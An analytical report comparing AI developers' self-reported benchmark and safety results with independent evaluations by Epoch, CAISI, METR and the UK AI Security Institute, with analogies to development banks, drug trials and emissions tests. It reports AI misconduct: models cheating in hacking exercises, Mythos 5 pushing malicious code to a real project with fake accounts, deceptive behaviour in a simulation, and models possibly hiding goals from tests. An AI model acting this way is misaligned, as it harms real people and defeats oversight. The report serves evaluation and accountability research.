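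If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value, even though every test was fair. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is normally genuine, but readers can't tell how much from the published score alone.

Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, by then its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. On GPQA Diamond, Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points higher than Epoch's, though this was the largest such excess among the eight models Epoch compared. Re-running a single test on the released model would not have exposed the problem.

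The best-known discrepancy involves OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when other models managed less than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, later measured about 10%. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had let the model use far more computing power and eventually released a different version, tuned for chat. OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's result, so the 25% was the top of a range it had disclosed, though most people remembered only the higher score.

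Epoch was not a complete outsider in this case. It acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding quiet until OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch still published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's.

Developers can select which tests to report as well as which versions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of tests, it looked similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to this set before seeing any results.

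DeepSeek's individual scores were more accurate than the overall impression they gave, as with aid projects that report meeting easy targets. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, but the model fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had left out, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. It scored 44% on PortBench, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it had roughly matched on the tests DeepSeek reported.

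The few scores that can be set side by side look like this:

| Model | Test | Developer (%) | CAISI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.6 | 73.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | ExploitBench (building cyberattacks) | 24.4 | 21.4, later 24 |

DeepSeek published the GPQA score on its model card, and SemiAnalysis lists the company's SWE-bench figure. CAISI warns that its own SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and limits on how much text a model may process. Some of the 7-point gap therefore comes from how CAISI runs the test.

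The ExploitBench row shows how much an outsider's score for the same model can change. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the model 21.4% on 8 July. Two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24%. Z.ai published its own figure of 24.4% afterwards, on the model card for GLM-5.2's successor, *GLM-5.3*. By then, a low score for GLM-5.2 would have made GLM-5.3 look better, but Z.ai's figure shows no sign of being understated.

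Z.ai's broad claim about GLM-5.2 also held up less well than its scores. CAISI reproduced the company's results on GPQA and on a mathematics test. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores on other mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who had never seen that prompt might have accused the company of exaggerating.

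CAISI's conclusions also call for some caution. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train on its questions, but nobody else can check the result. The Decoder writes that CAISI, as part of the US government, probably has a political agenda, and cites another index on which the gap between US and Chinese models has stayed about the same rather than widened. SPAR found no significant difference between the two countries' developers, so the DeepSeek and Z.ai cases are poor evidence of a specifically Chinese habit.

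### When a low score is the convenient one

A company that sells a model wants it to look capable. But several companies have promised stricter precautions once a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or do AI research by itself. A low score on tests for those abilities lets them release the model with less trouble and expense.

A developer can also easily get a flattering low score by accident, without cheating. Bringing out everything a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation, takes work. The score drops if the model lacks a tool it needs, gives up early or puts its answer in the wrong format, although a determined user could fix all of these problems.

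Capability tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, because a failure may only mean that the test was poor, whereas really solving a task shows that the model has the ability. When two testers get different scores from the same model, the higher one is usually nearer to what the model can do, provided that it didn't cheat, get lucky or memorise the answers. In aid projects, the independent rating was lower than the managers' and probably closer to the truth. In dangerous-capability tests, the worrying case is an independent score higher than the developer's.

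*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples, including one from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the non-profit evaluator METR. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a model widely known as Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51. Anthropic measured 0.24 for its newer Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

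Sonnet 3.6 is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that Anthropic had scored 10 points higher than Epoch did on GPQA. The company's figure was higher than the outsider's on a test that helps to sell a model and lower on a test for a dangerous ability. If one simply averaged the differences, they would partly cancel out. It is better to count them according to whom they favour:

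Where a high score helps the developer: favourable gap = developer's score − outsider's score

Where a low score helps the developer: favourable gap = outsider's score − developer's score

Sonnet 3.6's gaps are then both positive, at 10 points on GPQA and 0.30 on RE-Bench. Epoch attributed the GPQA gap to settings, and Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable to METR's, so neither gap shows intent. Stein-Perlman criticizes Anthropic for not explaining why the scores weren't comparable, but also says that the post's examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show how large an elicitation gap can be, but not its usual size.

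In the most extreme example, other researchers repeated Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman judged that the model was still not dangerous, but Meta's test did not justify that conclusion.

### How many tries

Changing the number of attempts can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in its test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later allowed several attempts and recalculated the score as about 0.72, according to Stein-Perlman.

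The arithmetic makes such a jump less surprising. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 15% chance of solving each task on a single try, it should solve about 56% of the tasks within five tries and 80% within ten. If it instead always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 15% however many tries it gets. A single-try score of 15% is therefore consistent with a ten-try score anywhere from 15% to 80%.

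The ten-try score is the relevant one when the user can recognise success. Someone attacking a computer can run ten pieces of code and see which one works, but someone with ten laboratory procedures may have no quick way to tell which is right. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that an ability that appears 10% of the time is probably easy to strengthen. By the time of Stein-Perlman's post, the company was giving models one try at AI research tasks.

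Outside evaluators also have to make choices like these. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. But the lower one may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly.

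It isn't always obvious whether a higher or lower score benefits the developer. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building cyberattacks. Firms that defend networks will pay for a model with that skill, so a result that might once have appeared only as a warning can now help sales.

Readers could correct for much of this if developers described their tests fully, but many descriptions are incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on chemical and biological tests with a checklist of what they should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. The problem has continued since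 then. In September 2026, two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

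## What have outsiders found when they checked developers' safety claims?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with AI developers that the risks from their models were low, but they have often found the developers' evidence too weak to show it. The evaluator METR graded 36 claims in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It rejected none but found significant problems in the reasoning behind 14. Outsiders who tested how models behave have seen many cases of misconduct, though they rarely measured the same thing as the developer. Outsiders have checked only a small part of what developers claim, and the developers usually chose which part.

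### Reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

In 2025 Anthropic submitted an assessment of sabotage risk for independent review, similar to a bank's validation of its models. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting flaws in safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

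In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion. Its reviewers read the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from alignment tests, which examine whether a model reliably acts as intended. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which people and monitoring software check for signs of trouble. Training that puts pressure on this reasoning can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

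A validator who only read the file would have repeated that mistake. But the reviewers still depended on Anthropic to find it. They could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power it had used for different models, and they managed to interview only one employee who had not seen the official answers. That employee's account had no major inconsistencies with the official answers.

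METR's list of issues shrank from 23 in an earlier draft to 12 in the published review, largely because Anthropic kept revising its report. As with IDB's ratings in 2025, the published result understates how much the two sides disagreed at first. For later reports, METR published reviews of both the original and the revised version, and it recommends the review of the original.

The reviewers graded each major claim separately:

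| Anthropic report | Claims graded | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (2026) | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (2026) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The totals are sums of the grades in the reviews, and they are less solid than they look because many of the claims depend on one another. In the second report, three of the five "mostly agree" grades went to kinds of sabotage that Anthropic had discounted partly because of the same alignment tests. The rise in reasoning problems from 3 to 8 is also partly an artefact, because Anthropic had already revised the report in the first row but not the one in the second.

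A deeper difference from aid is that METR was judging the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, whereas somebody can go back to a finished road years later to see whether it has held up. If the chance really is very low, the catastrophe will probably never happen, and its absence would not show whether the estimate was right.

### What a clean test result is worth

The main dispute over Opus 4.6 was whether the model could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic claimed that the tests had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the first claim but was uncertain about the second.

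The first claim is worth little without the second. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has dangerous goals, and let d be the chance that the tests would reveal them. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 5%, an invented figure. A clean result from tests that would catch 90% of such models lowers p to 0.5%. If the tests would catch half of them, p falls to 2.6%, and if they would catch a tenth, it falls only to 4.5%.

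METR doubted that d was high, both because Opus 4.6 might recognise that it was being tested and because outsiders had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. The model had behaved deceptively while running a simulated vending business. It had also cheated in 19 runs while METR was measuring its abilities, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although the reviewers used different software and cheating checks for the two models. None of this showed dangerous goals, but it suggested that the tests could miss problems.

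Developers' errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The reviewers became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

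### Right answer, weak evidence

Another Anthropic report from February 2026 assessed the risk that AI could automate research and so speed up dangerous developments. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought so.

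Five of them had originally answered differently. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, and four then gave the lower answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) objected to the miscount, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

The follow-ups could only make the result more reassuring, because Anthropic did not ask the eleven people who had given reassuring answers to reconsider. Even the lowest answer on the form was weak reassurance, since it covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. METR noted in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on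 the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to show it. On that evidence alone, they would probably have disagreed. They were persuaded by their own testing and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research. Public use without major incidents had also made METR more confident about sabotage. Evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so the reviewers' agreement does not show that the decision was well supported at the time.

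The automated-research report might well have failed under the development banks' rules, which count missing evidence against a project, but METR could use whatever it knew from elsewhere. Counting rejected conclusions would therefore make Anthropic's self-assessment look better than the same count would make a bank's look.

### A disagreement close to the line

The reviewers came closest to overturning a verdict in November 2026, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026), which again covered automated research, that August. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

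Anthropic's policy appears to set the threshold at capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

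Nobody can measure anywhere near precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their best estimate was also about 2, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

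Readers can't judge this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, because it might help competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

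### OpenAI's open-weight model

METR's review for OpenAI was narrower. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for finding out. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

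The reviewers made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight. OpenAI fully carried out five of the six that the reviewers considered urgent. One led OpenAI to re-run a biology test after fixing errors that had made models look more capable than they were. The correction made the results more accurate and also benefited OpenAI.

The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for a "High", or dangerous, level of capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. Unlike a bank's validator, who knows the pass mark, METR helped improve the measurements without learning what score would have stopped the release.

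METR later agreed that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier models. From its own tests, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours, which was in line with the existing trend.

### Testing how models behave

Outsiders can also test a model directly instead of reviewing the developer's argument. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models. Because neither company was repeating a measurement the other had published, the results don't measure any inflation in self-reported scores.

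Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run tests that allow a fair comparison between models. In July 2026 it reported how often five of them cheated in hacking exercises. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1 |
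| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8 |

That is about 11% of runs overall. When the institute later asked the models whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute counted any action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned by the rules. A developer that counted only explicit rule-breaking could honestly report a lower rate from the same transcripts, so subtracting a system card's figure from these would be a mistake.

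The same month, an AISI test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the evaluators had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that the company uses in its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

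The institute and the company each investigated and published their findings on 23 October. They agreed on the main point, that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, which could reflect improved training or just greater awareness of being tested.

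The institute's researchers also examined whether the model attacked because it thought the people were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

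The misconduct in 9 of 43 runs doesn't show that Anthropic inflated its safety rating when it claimed in August that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Those runs measure the rate of misconduct in one hacking exercise with safeguards off, and with so few of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's claim was a judgement about the likelihood and severity of catastrophes in the model's actual use. A model could misbehave often in such exercises and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The incident is better evidence against the weaker assumption that a model will stay within its instructions when nothing physically stops it from going beyond them.

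Differences between model versions also complicate these checks. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic allowed METR to ask about what Apollo had seen. The developer may fix real bad behaviour in an early version before release.

### Results with and without safeguards

Defences that their authors reported as strong have often done much worse under independent testing. An outsider therefore needs to know how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, even when its rate of harmful answers is low.

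In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety group FAR.AI argue that developers should always report both. They illustrated the point with four models that are now old. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past its safeguards, then how often it complied with dangerous requests on the same subjects. The last column below is the approximate product of the two results.

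| Model | Correct on chemistry questions (%) | Dangerous requests it complied with (%) | Dangerous requests answered correctly (%, rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75 | 50 | 35–38 |
| o1 | 70–75 | under 15 | under 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | under 15 | under 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | under 15 | under 7 |

With its safeguards working, o1 looks much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but without them it would be as dangerous as GPT-4o. To show both facts, a developer would have to report the compliance rate, which measures how well the safeguards work, as well as the chemistry score, which indicates how dangerous the model would be without them. The multiplication is crude, since answering a quiz question is easier than giving somebody usable instructions. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

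When Bowen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported dangerous capabilities for Claude 3.5 using a version that rarely refused, with no results for the safeguarded model. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Comparing Anthropic's figures with Google's therefore meant comparing a model without safeguards to one with them. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, so that someone outside the company can check both kinds of result.

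Safeguards can also lapse unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be more serious than before, though still no higher than "low". For anything the filter did not cover, only results obtained without the filter were relevant.

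### Who decides what gets checked

Nobody keeps a full count of developers' safety claims, so the share that outsiders have checked is unknown, but METR's record gives some idea of the scale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, without the companies' involvement. METR has also published at least six reviews of developers' own risk work, five for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. All 36 graded claims came from Anthropic.

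Outsiders have checked Google's and Meta's safety claims less, but both companies took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, so the result is closer to a field evaluation than to a validation.

If developers choose which claims outsiders review, the record can be misleading even if every review is accurate. In a made-up example, developers make 100 safety claims, 20 of which are wrong, and outsiders review 30. If the 30 are a random sample, the reviewers should find about six wrong ones. If they are the claims developers feel surest about, the reviewers might find two, and a reader would conclude that 7% of claims are wrong instead of 20%. The reviews could also overstate the error rate, if companies seek outside help mainly with their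 most capable models or hardest questions. Companies that invite reviewers may also be more careful than those that don't, so Anthropic's results are a poor guide to other companies' results.

The banks avoid this problem at the first stage by validating every completion report. Outside reviews of AI developers' reports can omit sections that matter. METR did not review the two sections of Anthropic's February 2026 report on chemical and biological weapons, the area where the company later disclosed the gap in its filter. A reviewer working from documents might well have missed the gap too, but METR had no chance to ask about it. METR reviewed two of the four kinds of risk in the August report.

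A company can also influence which reviews the public sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but let the review appear without redactions. During the two reviews of the February reports, Anthropic had also let METR announce that they were under way, which would have made it easier for the public to notice if a review was never published.

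Nothing so far obliges a company to keep submitting its models for outside testing, even if it has done so before. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). There was therefore no institute result to compare with Anthropic's own when the model was released. Only weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the model's predecessor attacked a real software project.

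## What size of inflation should one expect in developers' safety results?

When a computer marks the answers, an outsider will probably get within about five points of the score a developer reports. The margin should be wider for safety results. A model may be two or three times as good at a dangerous task as its developer's test suggests, a safeguard may fail several times as often as reported, and a routine independent review would overturn perhaps one in ten "low risk" verdicts. The last three figures are rough guesses based on little evidence, and none of the four accounts for mistakes that developers and outsiders both make.

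The table's second column gives the closest measured comparison between developers and outsiders. The third column is an estimate, based on that comparison and the evidence below, of the difference that a competent outsider with full access would find.

| Type of result | Measured comparison | Inferred difference | Developer's figure tends to be | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-scored benchmark, same set-up | 1.1 points on average for seven models (Epoch AI); 5.0 points for 194 pairs of scores (SPAR) | 0–5 points | Too high | Fairly high for exam questions, low for long tasks |
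| Dangerous capability | METR's score was 2.4 times Anthropic's on part of RE-Bench | Ability 1–3 times the reported score | Too low | Low |
| Safeguard failure rate | None on the same measure | 1–5 times the reported rate in ordinary use; no useful ceiling against determined attackers | Too low | Low |
| Overall judgement, such as "low risk" | METR rejected 0 of 36 claims and found significant problems in the reasoning behind 14 | 0–25% of verdicts overturned; 25–50% poorly supported | Too reassuring | Very low |

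The benchmark estimate has the best support because Epoch AI reran the tests itself. SPAR's higher average probably includes some differences in set-up, so it serves as the upper end of the range. The range holds only if both testers give the model the same prompts, tools and memory, since changing the memory settings alone raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The range also excludes the effect of choosing which tests to publish.

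The known gaps for dangerous capabilities are larger, but Stein-Perlman picked out striking cases, so the typical gap is probably much smaller. The range starts at no understatement because developers also overstate capabilities, as OpenAI did in the biology test that it had to correct.

The estimate for overall judgements is the least certain. It rests on METR's 36 claims, which came from three reports by one company, and many of them depend on one another. If the claims were independent and typical of the industry, finding none to reject would rule out a rejection rate above about 8%, with 95% confidence. If each report counts as a single observation, that limit rises to 63%.

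The banks therefore provide the upper end of the range. Evaluators overturned 23% of managers' claims of success at IDB in 2025 and 33% at ADB in 2024. Some of those reversals happened because the banks, unlike METR, count missing evidence as failure, so a ceiling of a quarter seems high enough for AI.

### Why percentage points do not carry over

There seems to be no case in which a developer and an outsider both measured a safeguard's failure rate on the same requests, so an estimate has to draw on other fields, such as development banking. The banks' gaps can't be added to a small failure rate, though. If a developer reports that its safeguards fail on 1% of dangerous requests, adding IDB's 19-point gap would raise that to 20%, or twenty times the reported rate. At IDB, the same gap only roughly doubled the failure rate, from 18% to 37%.

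Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so if p is the success rate:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

IDB's managers rated 82% of projects successful, which is odds of 4.6 to 1. The evaluators' 63% is odds of 1.7 to 1, so the managers' odds were about 2.7 times as high. At ADB in 2024, 96% against 64% is 24 to 1 against 1.8 to 1, a factor of about 13. If r is a reported failure rate and k is one of these factors, the corrected failure rate is:

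kr / (1 − r + kr)

A reported rate of 1% then becomes about 2.6% with IDB's factor and 12% with ADB's.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that the evaluators were right and that the same factor applies to rare failures as to common ones. It also assumes that safeguard tests go wrong in the way that project ratings do. A project manager may grade one project too kindly, whereas a developer is more likely to count its failures correctly but try the wrong requests. Even if the first and last of these assumptions were true, the answer would depend heavily on the scale:

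| How to apply the gap to a reported 1% failure rate | With IDB's 2025 gap | With ADB's 2024 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Add the percentage points | 20% | 33% |
| Multiply the failure rate | 2.1% | 9% |
| Multiply the odds of failure | 2.6% | 12% |
| Shift along a bell curve | 4% | 18% |

The last row assumes that quality follows a bell curve with a fixed pass mark, and shifts the curve down by the distance that separated managers' ratings from evaluators'. The bank data don't show which of the last three methods is right for AI.

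ADB's factor of 13 is also unstable because it depends on just three projects that managers rated unsuccessful in 2024. If they had rated six unsuccessful, the factor would have been about 6. ADB's average for 2016–2023 gives a factor of 2.4, close to IDB's, while IDB Invest's one-point gap in 2025 implies almost no correction. A factor between 1 and 3 therefore summarizes the banks better than 13 does.

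The correction matters less when an attacker can keep trying, because software can make dozens of attempts as easily as a few. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 69 attempts. At 2.6% it takes about 26 attempts, and at 12% five or six.

The time that an expert needs to defeat a safeguard may be more informative. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The table gives no ceiling for determined attackers because, although safeguards had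 improved a great deal, none of them would have stopped a skilled attacker with several hours to spend.

### Drug trials

Drug companies also test the products they sell, and researchers have compared their trials with independent ones for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Trials of drugs and medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other trials (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

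The banks' figures are similar on that scale. The success rate based on managers' ratings was 1.19 times the rate based on evaluators' ratings at ADB in 2016–2023, and 1.30 times at IDB in 2025. The similarity could be a coincidence, because bank evaluators re-rate the same project, while most of the drug comparisons use different trials. Companies may sponsor more trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference between sponsored and other trials is real.

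When Lundh and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that industry trials were no worse than others on most standard signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Industry trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. A reviewer who checked only for these signs would therefore have missed whatever made the industry results more favourable. The same could happen to an outsider who checks that an AI developer ran its safety tests properly but doesn't ask why it chose those tests.

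The conclusions of industry trials also matched their results less often than those of other trials did, at 0.83 times the rate. Only six papers measured this, but it is a reason to expect more inflation in a developer's overall judgement than in the scores behind it. The evidence on harms, which are closest to AI safety, is too weak to use, because four papers gave a ratio of 1.37 with a margin from 0.64 to 2.93.

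Newer trials show that the same gap can look small or large depending on the scale. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference is only 12 percentage points, but the odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry-only funding, a slightly larger ratio than at IDB. All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison may understate the full effect of sponsorship.

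### Car emissions

New cars in Europe get an official carbon dioxide emissions figure from a laboratory test, and since 2021 they have also carried meters that record how much fuel they burn on the road. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) compared the two for about 617,000 cars first registered in 2021. On the road, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figure and diesel cars 18.1% more. The sample covered only 7% of that year's cars, and they were heavier than average. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, used readings from about 8 million cars and put the combined gap at 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023.

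Most of this gap can arise without anyone misreporting a test. A laboratory can't reproduce every hill, cold morning and impatient driver, so a car can score accurately on the official test and still use more fuel on the road. An outsider who repeated the laboratory test would get roughly the official figure and so wouldn't find the gap.

The official emissions figure for plug-in hybrids also depends on how people behave, because it assumes that owners will charge the battery and drive much of the distance on electricity. Owners did this much less than expected, and the European Commission found that real emissions were 3.5 times the official value. By 2023 the factor was about 5, according to Díaz and colleagues. Safeguard failure rates similarly depend on which requests the developer thinks people will make and how hard it expects them to try to get past the safeguards. The upper end of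 the table's range for ordinary use comes from plug-in hybrids, so its reliability depends on how well the comparison holds.

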